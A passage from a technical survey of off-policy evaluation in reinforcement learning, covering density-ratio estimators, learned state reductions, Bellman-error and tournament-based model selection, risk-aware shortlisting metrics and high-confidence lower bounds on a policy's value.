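All four reductions meet only the first condition, so the theory does not guarantee that the method learns the right ratios. In practice, AbstractBestDICE had lower errors than BestDICE with the same amount of data. It was also less sensitive to the learning rate, including on AntUMaze with only five logged episodes, and its training was often more stable.

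These results are encouraging, but the experiments favor the method in several ways. For each amount of data, the plotted error is the lowest from any tested learning rate, and choosing that rate requires knowing the true value. BestDICE had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute errors are too optimistic. Pavse and Hanna also changed the rewards on two tasks to meet the first condition. On Walker2D, for example, they rewarded distance from the start instead of the usual progress at each step. The main comparison is only with BestDICE, so it does not show whether the smaller state closes the gap with FQE.

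The choice of variables matters as well as their number. On Reacher, Pavse and Hanna also tried keeping only the distance from the arm to the goal, a single number, or only the three-dimensional vector between them. Both reductions preserve the reward, yet both were unreliable and could need more data than the full 11 variables, so fewer dimensions do not always make ratios easier to learn. Pavse and Hanna suggest that the network could no longer distinguish the states and gave them all similar ratios. Another possible reason is that distance without velocity poorly predicts where the arm goes next, which violates the second condition.

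In variants of TwoPath that broke the second or third condition, AbstractBestDICE generally failed to recover the correct ratios. A user could not easily notice this on a real task, because the conditions are hard to check from a log.

Reducing the state also does little to reduce the variability of the action ratio. On Walker2D, the behaviour policy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the target policy's 0.1. With 6 action variables, the action ratio alone has a second moment of about 2,100. If the merged states met the third condition, and the behaviour policy also acted the same way in each of them, the second moment would stay the same however few state variables were left.

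The success of AbstractBestDICE shows that irrelevant detail was the problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Removing variables simultaneously gives the network fewer inputs, makes the exact ratios less uneven, and gives the method expert knowledge about what determines the reward.

### Learning what to discard

Clinicians can't reduce a patient's state to two coordinates by hand, so a natural next step is to learn the reduction from the logged data. Several follow-up papers do this, but mostly for value-based estimators.

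In a second paper from the same year, Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, train a network to place state-action pairs close together if they have similar rewards now and lead to similar rewards later. For two state-action pairs $x$ and $y$, the distance is

$$d(x,y)=|r(x)-r(y)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(x',y')\big]$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the pairs that come next if the target policy chooses the actions. Two pairs can never differ in value by more than this distance, so pairs at distance zero are safe to merge. FQE then runs on the learned features. The method, ROPE, never needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

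The table gives the error as a fraction of the gap between the target policy's value and that of a random policy. Estimating the target policy's value to be the same as the random policy's would give an error of 1. Each log has a million transitions, and half of the "mixed" log comes from the target policy.

| Robot | State and action variables | Method | Random log | Medium log | Mixed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
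| HalfCheetah | 23 | FQE | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 23 | ROPE | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Walker2D | 23 | FQE | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| Walker2D | 23 | ROPE | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 14 | FQE | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| Hopper | 14 | ROPE | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The learned features prevented FQE from diverging and usually made it much more accurate. Doubling the size of FQE's network did not have the same effect. Limiting FQE's regression targets to the range of possible values stopped the divergence, but training remained very unstable. ROPE did worst on the random logs, where rewards vary so little that most state-action pairs look alike and the representation can collapse.

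Value-based methods have optimisation problems too, and these don't track the number of variables either. Plain FQE diverged on Hopper, the robot with the fewest variables, even when half the logged data came from the target policy. It converged on HumanoidStandup, which has 393 state and action variables, with a similar mix of data and a tenth as much of it. Fu and colleagues' version of FQE gave usable estimates on Hopper in DOPE, so implementation details must matter a great deal.

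Bisimulation groups states by their rewards and their futures. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the bisimulation training objective may be ineffective when the dataset is finite, which is true of all logged data. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) continues this line of work on value functions.

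*Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) uses a different method, STAR, which groups states into a finite set and corrects for the policy mismatch with importance weights. In *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States*, Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that STAR was the most accurate method on one of their four tasks and the least accurate on the other three.

Hao and colleagues' method compresses the state repeatedly, alternating between two rules. The first keeps information that helps predict the reward and the next compressed state. The second works backwards in time and keeps information that helps predict the behaviour policy's action probabilities and the previous step. Each round also keeps the target policy's action probabilities, to meet the third of Pavse and Hanna's conditions. FQE on the compressed states was the most accurate method on three tasks and the second most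 accurate on the fourth. However, the theory does not account for errors in learning the compression, which can accumulate over rounds, and there is no established way to choose the number of rounds.

### Adding variables that don't matter

The cleanest test of dimension would do the opposite of Pavse and Hanna's. It would start with a task on which a density-ratio method works and add variables that neither policy can influence and that affect nothing else. The exact density ratios would stay the same, because the new variables have the same distribution under both policies. Coverage of everything relevant would also stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would have to come from learning in a larger space.

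Small errors in the ratio could plausibly cause such a loss. Suppose a method uses a linear ratio and gives each irrelevant variable a false coefficient with a typical size of 0.1. If the variables are independent and have variance 1, each adds 0.01 to the ratio's second moment, so 296 of them add about 3. A second moment that should have been 1.5 would be 4.5, which would cut the log's effective sample size to a third. Because the errors are unrelated to the reward, they would mostly add noise to the estimate rather than bias.

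Hao and colleagues came close to testing whether irrelevant inputs harm density-ratio estimates more than value estimates, but they did not include a density-ratio method. They added irrelevant variables to Cartpole, which has 4 state variables, and LunarLander, which has 8, to bring each to 300. FQE did worse on all 300 variables than on any of the learned compressions. The main results do not include FQE on the original variables, so they don't show how much damage the padding did. FQE also did worse without compression on two Atari games that had no padding.

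### Weighing the explanations

Difficulty with optimisation is the best-supported explanation for why density-ratio methods fail. DualDICE and GradientDICE failed on HalfCheetah even when there was no distribution mismatch to correct, and they learned slowly on a chain of five states. SR-DICE did much better by replacing the saddle-point problem with regression. Hao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to suspect the training, showing that value-based and density-ratio estimators become essentially equivalent if the value function and the density ratio are both linear in suitable features. SR-DICE's theorem is similar, and Yu and colleagues found almost identical errors when both methods used tables. The large gaps appear when each method trains its own neural networks.

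One comparison of error bounds in Hao and colleagues' analysis favours value functions. When both methods use tables, the bound for the value function shrinks with the square root of the total number of transitions, but the bound for the ratios shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. For 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, the first bound is divided by about 224 and the second by about 7. These are upper limits, so the true difference in error may be much smaller.

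Poor coverage is a serious problem for every method, and no change in training can supply missing data. But poor coverage can't explain the failure with identical policies, and it doesn't explain why value-based methods often do better on the same data. Representation also matters, but its effect depends on the method. Successor features helped DualDICE and hurt GradientDICE, and on Reacher a smaller state could be worse than the full one.

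The case for dimension as a separate cause is weaker. The failures begin at 3 variables or fewer, and GradientDICE remained competitive at 376. The divergence on Atari is the best evidence for it, though the batch size may have caused that divergence. Dimension probably makes the other problems worse, by making exact ratios more uneven when many variables shift and by giving an unstable training method more ways to fail. Running BestDICE, SR-DICE and FQE on Cartpole with 0, 30 and 300 irrelevant variables would take little compute and would measure the second effect directly.

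## Choosing an estimator and its settings without the true value

A benchmark score can overstate the accuracy a practitioner will get. Most estimators require choosing a network, a learning rate and a stopping point, and researchers with a simulator can check those choices against the policy's true value. A hospital that has only logged data must choose without that check.

Using the true value to pick a setting can greatly reduce the reported error even if no setting is better than another. Suppose 20 settings produce estimates whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The average absolute error is about 8, but the smallest of the 20 absolute errors averages about 0.6. A researcher who reports the best setting therefore gets an error about 13 times smaller by luck alone. The effect is weaker in practice because estimates from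 the same log tend to share their errors.

The two main benchmarks limit this advantage in different ways. Fu and colleagues tuned the variational power method on DOPE's Cartpole task using the true values, then kept the same settings for the other tasks. A practitioner could do much the same by tuning on a simulator first. But settings that suit Cartpole's 5 state variables may not suit a task with 67, so the results may understate how well the method can do on harder tasks. In COBS, Voloshin and colleagues fixed the settings for each environment, so they could not choose the best settings for each experiment. Neither approach establishes which settings a practitioner should use on a new log.

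### Estimators that tolerate poor settings

One option is to prefer an estimator whose accuracy depends little on its settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Saito, Udagawa and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure this. Each run draws settings and a target policy at random, resamples the log with replacement, applies the estimator and records the squared error. Hundreds of runs give a distribution of errors, and one useful summary is the average error in the worst 30% of runs.

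On 30,000 records from the Open Bandit Dataset, the mean errors of seven estimators were within 4% of each other. In the worst 30% of runs, however, the doubly robust estimators had errors 27% higher than those of a plain regression that predicts the reward. With 300,000 records, the regression had the highest mean error, almost 11 times that of importance weighting with capped weights, which had the lowest.

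The ranking of estimators changed again on a coupon platform, where Saito and colleagues had data from three policies and 39,687 users. When the outcome was whether a user consumed any content, capped importance weighting had a mean error 29 times that of weighted importance sampling. The platform adopted weighted importance sampling, which has no settings to choose when the action probabilities are known.

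Estimating the action probabilities can lead to very large errors. On a satellite-image dataset, three of the four doubly robust estimators had worst-case errors more than 50 million times the best estimator's. The fitted model had given some actions probabilities close to zero, which made their weights enormous.

The procedure needs a measured value for each target policy, so on real data it requires logs from at least two policies. Saito and colleagues tested the procedure only on one-step decisions, which do not involve occupancy ratios. The same procedure could show how often BestDICE works across a range of learning rates, which would be more useful to a practitioner than its score at a single rate.

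Another option is to combine estimators instead of choosing one. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) averages several estimates with weights based on their variances and covariances. On one Open Bandit campaign, the resulting confidence interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's. But the weights favour estimates with low variance, so a biased estimate with a misleadingly narrow interval can bias the average. This is a serious concern for FQE and learned density ratios, because their biases are hard to measure.

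### Why a small Bellman error can mislead

To choose settings from a log alone, we need a substitute for the unknown error in the value. The usual candidate is the *Bellman error*, the amount by which a value function $Q$ breaks the equation that the true one satisfies:

$$Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\big]$$

The Bellman error is zero for every state-action pair only if $Q$ is the true value function. But a smaller Bellman error does not always mean a smaller value error. Suppose two candidates estimate the value of "always heat", and the room was warm at the start of half the logged hours of heating.

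| | Heating a warm room | Heating a cold room | Bellman errors (warm, cold) | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error from a cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 6 | 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 8 | 7 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Candidate B | 6 | 4.5 | 0, −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Candidate A has the smaller Bellman error but four times the value error. If a candidate overestimates the value by a constant $c$ everywhere, most of the error cancels between the two sides of the Bellman equation, leaving $(1-\gamma)c$. At DOPE's discount factor of 0.995, a constant value error of 2 would leave a Bellman error of 0.01.

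Missing coverage makes this worse. If the log contained no heating in a warm room, a candidate could assign that state-action pair a value of 10 and assign heating in a cold room a value of −0.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.6. Its Bellman error on the logged hours of heating would be zero, but its estimate of the value from a cold start would be 3.6 too high.

The Bellman error is also hard to measure because it contains an average over next states, and the log usually contains only one next state for each state and action. DualDICE needed a second network for the same reason. The simplest shortcut is to use the single logged next state and square the difference, which gives the squared temporal-difference error. Squaring adds the variance of the target, and this variance depends on the candidate.

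Suppose the first step of an episode gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the episode ends after one more step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value function has an average squared temporal-difference error of 10.1. A wrong candidate that values the two states at 8 and 2 has a lower error of 5.6, even with unlimited data, because its predictions vary less.

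### The 2023 reappraisal of Bellman errors

Earlier failures had led many researchers to stop using Bellman errors to choose among candidate models. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) identified three likely causes of these failures: the error estimates were inaccurate, the logs lacked variety, or all the candidates had large Bellman errors.

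Their analysis concerns the value function of the best possible policy. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\psi$ of the data, and the root-mean-square Bellman error is $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{root-mean-square value error}\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}$$

With 17 yes-or-no state variables and two actions, there are $2^{18}$ state-action pairs, so $\psi$ is at most $2^{-18}$ and $1/\sqrt\psi$ is at least 512. At a discount factor of 0.9, a Bellman error of 0.01 then guarantees only that the value error is below about 51, even when the data cover all pairs equally. The true error may be much smaller, but high-dimensional states weaken guarantees for value functions as well as for density ratios.

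Zitovsky and colleagues estimate the Bellman error with Supervised Bellman Validation. For each candidate, the method fits a regression that predicts the reward plus the candidate's discounted value of the next state. The regression averages out the randomness in the next state. The method then compares the candidate's values with the regression's predictions on held-out data. Users can tune the regression with ordinary validation because they can calculate its targets from the log.

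FQE has no such check, and its settings matter a lot. On a bicycle-balancing task, the policies that FQE ranked highest scored 0.24 with one setting and 0.88 with another, where 1 is the best possible score. On a simulated mobile-health task, the scores were 0 and 0.98.

The method also worked with images. The table shows the average return of the five policies that each method ranked highest on four Atari games, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible selection and 100% is the best.

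| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |

The FQE figures come from one dataset per game and the others from three. For these results, the method required 10 million training transitions per dataset and took almost a week to run on six A100 GPUs. It also needs discrete actions and at least one candidate with a low Bellman error. In a four-state test where every candidate had a high Bellman error, the candidate with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the best candidate had a return of 0.953.

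The regressions also helped with network design. On Seaquest, Zitovsky and colleagues tried four designs, and those that predicted the regression targets better also learned better policies. The return rose from 7,169 with the standard design to 22,573 with the deepest. This fits Fu and colleagues' suggestion that value-based methods benefit from well-developed networks. Saddle-point methods such as BestDICE have no comparable regression target in the log, so their networks are harder to improve this way.

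### Tournaments between value functions

A tournament avoids fitting a new regression for each candidate. In their work on choosing between estimators, Liu and colleagues, who include Nan Jiang, ask who tunes the settings of the methods that are supposed to tune everything else. Their answer, LSTD-Tournament, uses the candidates to test each other. It gives candidate $i$ the score

$$\max_k\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\delta_i\big]\Big|,\qquad \delta_i=Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$$

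and selects the candidate with the lowest score. Because the method averages $\delta_i$ without squaring it, the noise in the next state cancels out. The true value function would score zero with unlimited data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 3,200 transitions from Hopper and 15 candidates, which they produced by changing the simulator's gravity or noise. The method was consistently accurate, while each rival did very badly in some environments. More complicated selectors that could also query the candidate simulators generally did no better. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount, because very different candidates are easy to tell apart and a wrong choice among very similar ones adds little error to the estimate.

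However, the method's guarantee weakens when candidates are nearly identical, as they may be if they differ only in learning rate. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, proposed a method that avoids this problem. It is called pairwise Bellman validation and works as follows:

1. Fit the candidates on one part of the log and keep the rest for validation.
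2. For each pair of candidates, calculate the difference $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$.
3. Calculate candidate $i$'s score against candidate $j$ on the validation data:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_D\big[h_{ij}(s,a)\,\delta_i\big]\Big|-\tfrac14\Big|\mathbb{E}_D\big[h_{ij}(s,a)\big(h_{ij}(s,a)-\gamma h_{ij}(s',\pi(s'))\big)\big]\Big|$$

4. Find each candidate's highest score against any opponent, including a function that is zero everywhere, and select the candidate whose highest score is lowest.

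If opponent $j$ is the true value function, $h_{ij}$ equals candidate $i$'s error, so the test puts the most weight where $i$ is most wrong. The second term limits the influence of bad opponents when $h_{ij}$ is large, because it grows with the square of $h_{ij}$ while the first term grows linearly.

In the thermostat example, the tournament picks the true function if it is among the candidates, because none of its scores is above zero. If the only candidates are A and B, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.36, so the tournament picks A, which has the larger value error. Cold rooms are overrepresented in the log, making up half of the logged hours of heating but only 10% of the target policy's time.

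A second version of the method corrects this by multiplying every term by the density ratio. With the exact ratios of 1.8 for a warm room and 0.2 for a cold one, A scores 0.28 and B scores −0.01, so the method selects B. Density ratios can therefore help select a value function even if nobody uses them to estimate the value directly.

### Guarantees and results

For the unweighted version, van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-p$, the selected function $\hat Q$ satisfies

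$$\|\hat Q-Q^\pi\|\le\|Q_{\text{best}}-Q^\pi\|+\frac{2}{\kappa}\,\|\text{Bellman error of }Q_{\text{best}}\|+\frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/p)}{n\,g}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the most accurate of the $K$ candidates, $n$ is the number of validation transitions, $C$ is a constant, and $g$ is 1 for independent transitions and smaller for dependent ones. All errors are root-mean-square averages over the data. Increasing the number of candidates from 15 to 60 increases the last term by only about 8% at 95% confidence.

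The key quantity, $\kappa$, measures how reliably the test detects a difference from the best candidate. When only A and B compete, $\kappa$ is about 0.21 and the bound allows an error of 3.7 even with unlimited data, so A's error of 2 is within the bound. A practitioner cannot calculate $\kappa$ without knowing which candidate is best.

The weighted version does not need $\kappa$. With exact density ratios and unlimited data, its error is at most 13 times the best candidate's at a discount factor of 0.9, and 41 times at 0.99. Errors in the ratios add to this bound.

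The table gives the mean absolute error of the value estimates after selection using 3,200 validation transitions. The Hopper errors are in units of return. The DOPE errors are averaged over 220 combinations of robot, D4RL log and policy, and are expressed as fractions of the gap in value between the best and worst target policies.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
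| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise validation with density ratios | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Every tournament clearly beat the squared temporal-difference error. On DOPE, though, the tournaments were nearly tied and none was accurate. Their errors averaged about 0.6, while guessing the midpoint between the best and worst policies' values would never be wrong by more than 0.5. This may be largely because the 60 FQE candidates in each case included no accurate function for a tournament to pick.

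Better coverage helped far more than a better selection method. Van der Laan and colleagues also collected logs for the same four robots in which each of the 11 target policies controlled about one-eleventh of the episodes. The average error fell to 0.091 without density ratios and 0.088 with them, a difference well within the noise.

### Can a tournament choose between density ratios?

Most of these methods compare only value functions or simulators, but van der Laan and colleagues also built a tournament for density ratios. It tests each candidate ratio $w_i$ on the balance equation, using the logarithm of its ratio to an opponent, $\ell_{ij}=\log(w_i/w_j)$, as the test function:

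$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_D\big[w_i(s,a)\big(\ell_{ij}(s,a)-\gamma\,\ell_{ij}(s',a')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{ij}(s_0,a_0)\big]\Big|-\frac{1-\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\sqrt{w_i}-\sqrt{w_j}\big)^2\Big]$$

The guarantee does not involve $\kappa$, because passing weight forward by one step shrinks errors in the ratio, as in FORE. But the candidates must be positive and bounded, and the data must meet FORE's coverage condition.

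Van der Laan and colleagues built 18 Hopper problems with known ratios so they could check the selected ratios directly. Each log was an equal mixture of three deterministic policies, so the exact ratio is a constant where the logged action matches the target policy's and zero elsewhere. The candidates were 56 versions of DualDICE and 56 of FORE, with different networks, learning rates and stopping points.

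| Candidates | Root-mean-square error of the selected ratio | Error in the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| FORE only | 1.47 | 0.313 |
| DualDICE only | 0.68 | 0.267 |
| Both | 1.08 | 0.411 |

The error in the average reward was higher with all 112 candidates than with either family alone, so the tournament cannot reliably identify the better family. The tournament did slightly better than a version of LSTD-Tournament adapted to density ratios, which had reward errors of 0.359, 0.278 and 0.433.

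More accurate ratios did not reliably improve the selection of value functions either. On the main Hopper benchmark, weighting by the new tournament's ratios gave a value error of 5.50, compared with 3.32 for the adapted LSTD-Tournament's ratios. Taking the fifth root of the ratios, which makes them much more even, reduced the errors to 2.31 and 1.90, but unweighted selection still had a lower error of 1.78.

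A practitioner can now use a log to choose settings for DualDICE, but not to choose between DualDICE and FQE, because no tournament described here compares a density ratio with a value function. The problems with known ratios all used Hopper, which has 11 state variables, so they do not show whether selection gets harder in larger state spaces. They also did not include BestDICE, whose poor results on DOPE may be partly due to its settings.

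## Deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy

Someone with a log and a set of candidate policies must decide which candidates are worth a trial and whether any of them is good enough to release. An estimator that overestimates every value by 50 points, like the one in the earlier four-policy example, can be useful for the first decision but dangerous for the second.

### Choosing which policies to trial

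A trial exposes people or equipment to every policy on the shortlist, so the bad ones matter as well as the best. Regret@k ignores them. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, adapt the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to divide a portfolio's gain over a safe baseline by its volatility. The baseline here is the behaviour policy's value, $V_b$, and the portfolio is the $k$ policies that the estimator ranks highest:

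$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\max_{j\in\text{top }k}V_j-V_b}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}(V_j-\bar V)^2}}$$

where $\bar V$ is the average true value on the shortlist.

Suppose the behaviour policy is worth 50. One estimator shortlists policies worth 100, 60 and 20, and another shortlists policies worth 90, 80 and 70. The first shortlist contains the best policy, but trying out the whole shortlist means running a policy 30 points worse than the behaviour policy. Each shortlist's score is its best policy's gain over the behaviour policy, divided by the standard deviation of the shortlisted values. The first scores 50/32.7 = 1.5 and the second scores 40/8.2 = 4.9. Kiyohara and colleagues also include the behaviour policy in each shortlist, which changes the scores to 1.7 and 2.7, so the second shortlist still scores higher.

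The score penalises spread, which is not quite the same as harm. A shortlist of policies worth 52, 51.9 and 51.8, without the behaviour policy, would score 24.5 despite offering almost no improvement. In one of the paper's examples, the behaviour policy is already very good, and an estimator that ranks at random scores higher than a cautious one because only risky choices are likely to find something better. A hospital with good current practice might well prefer the cautious estimator. Reporting the worst value on the shortlist next to the score would help.

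Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimators on seven small control tasks, each with 2 to 11 state variables and 10,000 logged episodes. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of 70 runs, from the best by mean squared error in 42, and from the best by regret in 59.

BestDICE was one of the five. On Mountain Car, which has 2 state variables, it had the lowest mean squared error and regret, but it was among the worst estimators once the shortlist had more than three policies. On Hopper, which has 11 state variables, BestDICE had the best score and FQE the worst, because FQE overestimated poor policies. Again, the number of state variables did not predict where the density-ratio method did badly. But the Hopper episodes lasted only 30 steps instead of the usual 1,000, to keep trajectory weights manageable, so this was an easy version of the task.

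The paper recommends trying at least four policies, because the scores fluctuate a lot with fewer. Using four makes the comparison of estimators more stable, but that is not a good reason to run a fourth policy that might hurt someone.

### A lower bound on one policy's value

Before releasing a policy, we want a figure that its value exceeds with known confidence. As *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out, a high predicted value is not enough. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and run the policy for $n$ independent episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

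$$V\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i-b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $X_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $b$ is the largest value it can take. In a trial, $b=1$. For a 95% bound that sits 0.05 below the average, $n$ has to be $\ln 20/(2\times0.05^2)$, or about 600 episodes.

When the policy is evaluated from logged data, $X_i$ is the return multiplied by the trajectory weight, and $b$ is the largest possible weight. The required number of episodes grows with the square of $b$, so it rises to about 60,000 if weights can reach 10. In the two-state example, the weight of a 20-step episode can reach 127,000, which would require about 10 trillion episodes.

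Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to remove the dependence on the largest possible weight. They cap each weighted return at some number $c$. Since returns are never negative, capping can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the value. Writing $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, with sample mean $\bar Y$ and variance $s_Y^2$, the bound is

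$$V\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Raising the cap $c$ inflates the last term of the bound, while lowering it discards real returns. The cap is chosen on a twentieth of the log and the bound is calculated on the rest, because the guarantee fails if the same data are used for both.

One test used a simplified Mountain Car task with 20-step episodes and 100,000 logged trajectories. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million for a value that cannot be negative. The new method, which caps weighted returns at about 100, gave a useful bound of 0.154, though it took 100,000 episodes of a very short task.

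This bound also holds when the target policy takes actions that never appear in the log. The weighted average leaves out whatever the policy earns there, which can only make the estimate too low. FQE would extrapolate instead, and could err in either direction. The bound requires correct action probabilities, which hospitals rarely have.

Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use normal approximations. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), compares the strict bound with a t-test and with the bootstrap, which recalculates the average on many resampled copies of the data. In 100,000 simulated tests of a 95% bound, the strict method was never wrong, the t-test's error rate rose towards 5% as samples grew, and the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout. But values from the simulated distribution almost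 never exceed ten times their mean, while trajectory weights can be thousands of times their mean.

Two other methods get tighter bounds by making stronger assumptions, which can't be confirmed from logged data alone. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) assumes a limit on how fast the value can change between similar states. It reports relative lower bounds of up to 0.85 on a problem where the 2015 method stayed near zero, and notes that the older method may need 10 million trajectories for a tight bound. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) assumes that the true value function belongs to a chosen class.

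### Testing many policies on one log

A 95% bound can be wrong 5% of the time for a single policy. If 50 candidates all fall just short of the threshold, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. To deal with this, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log to choose one candidate and test only that candidate on the rest.

Repeating the whole procedure raises the risk of an error. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper by stating that the guaranteed limit on the chance of an error over $k$ rounds is $k$ times the limit for one round. A team that plans ten rounds and wants a total error of at most 5% needs a 99.5% bound in each round, which takes about 1.8 times as many episodes as a 95% bound under Hoeffding's inequality.

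Bounds can also guide the choice between policies. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound for the weighted form of importance sampling in one-step decisions. Its bounds were tighter than those of the main competing methods and led to better choices of policy. Choosing by lower bound rather than by estimate is useful in practice because it penalizes policies for which the log contains little relevant data.

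### Intervals around a biased estimate

Exact density ratios would avoid the enormous weights. In the two-state example none exceeds 3.24, so Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 6,300 independent transitions. However, the inequality bounds the average of the weighted rewards, which is not the policy's value if the ratios are wrong. FQE has the same problem when its value function is wrong.

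A confidence interval reflects how much an estimate would vary but not its bias, so when the method is biased, more data makes the interval more misleading. Suppose a policy's true value is 0.5, but the method converges to 0.6 because of its function class or a gap in the data. With 100 episodes and a standard error of 0.1, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.80, and such intervals contain the true value about 83% of the time. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.01, and a typical interval runs from 0.58 to 0.62. Such intervals practically never contain the true value. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resampled log has the same gaps and every refitted model has the same limitations.

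Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, show this happening and propose two remedies. Both use a learned simulator, and both correct its errors with real episodes. DR-PPI estimates the policy's average value in four steps:

1. Fit the simulator on half the log and run the target policy in it.
2. For each real episode in the other half, reweight its return by importance sampling and subtract the return that the simulator predicts from the same starting state.
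3. Add the average of these differences to the simulated value.
4. Swap the halves, average the two results and calculate a normal-approximation interval.

The second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for patients or episodes starting in a particular state. It uses conformal prediction, which uses the range of a model's errors on held-out cases as the margin for a new case. The errors here are differences between real and simulated returns, reweighted to reflect the target policy.

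The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value.

| Setting | Policy's value | DR-PPI, average width | DR-PPI coverage | CP-Gen coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | 1,951 | 96% | 98% |
| Simulated sepsis | −0.56 | 1.17 | 96% | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 292 | 96% | 92% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 0.746 | 1.16 | 98% | 94% |

Each rate comes from 50 runs, or 25 for HalfCheetah, so the 92% figures are compatible with 95%. By contrast, bootstrapped intervals around a learned Q-function missed the true value in three of the four settings. When simulated episodes were added to importance sampling without a correction, the intervals missed it in all four.

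Valid intervals can still be too wide to use. The interval for the hospital records was wider than the policy's value, and in three of the four settings DR-PPI was hardly narrower than plain importance sampling. A conventional doubly robust method did far worse, producing an interval about $10^{31}$ wide on HalfCheetah.

The intervals also depend on the behaviour policy's action probabilities. In the inventory task, each of the 11 actions has a true probability of about 0.09. Shifting most of these probabilities by 0.02 reduced DR-PPI's coverage from 96% to 82%.

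High dimension weakens CP-Gen's guarantee too. The method pools episodes whose starting states lie within some radius of each other, and its error bound contains that radius raised to the power $-3d/2$ for $d$ state variables. With a radius of 0.5, this factor is about 180 for 5 variables and 47 million for 17. The term containing it shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. Coverage on HalfCheetah was fine, so the bound must be very loose there. Mandyam and colleagues describe their settings as moderate-dimensional and warn that a poor choice of radius matters more as dimension rises.

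### Adding a few trial episodes

Even a small number of trial runs can correct a bad offline ranking. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, start from an FQE estimate for every candidate and then decide, one episode at a time, which policy to run next. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each policy's value along with its uncertainty. The model treats two policies as similar if they choose similar actions in the logged states, so an episode of one policy also provides information about its neighbours. The next policy to run is the one with the highest score

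$$m_k+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_k$$

where $m_k$ is the predicted value, $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta$ sets how much to favour uncertain policies.

The experiments covered the nine RL Unplugged tasks in DOPE, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, with 50 to 200 candidate policies per experiment. The method beat both FQE alone and spreading trial episodes evenly over the candidates. On the robot-arm tasks, it needed fewer than 100 episodes to cut FQE's regret by more than half. Spreading episodes evenly did worse than FQE alone at these budgets, because one noisy episode per policy is less informative than a decent FQE estimate.

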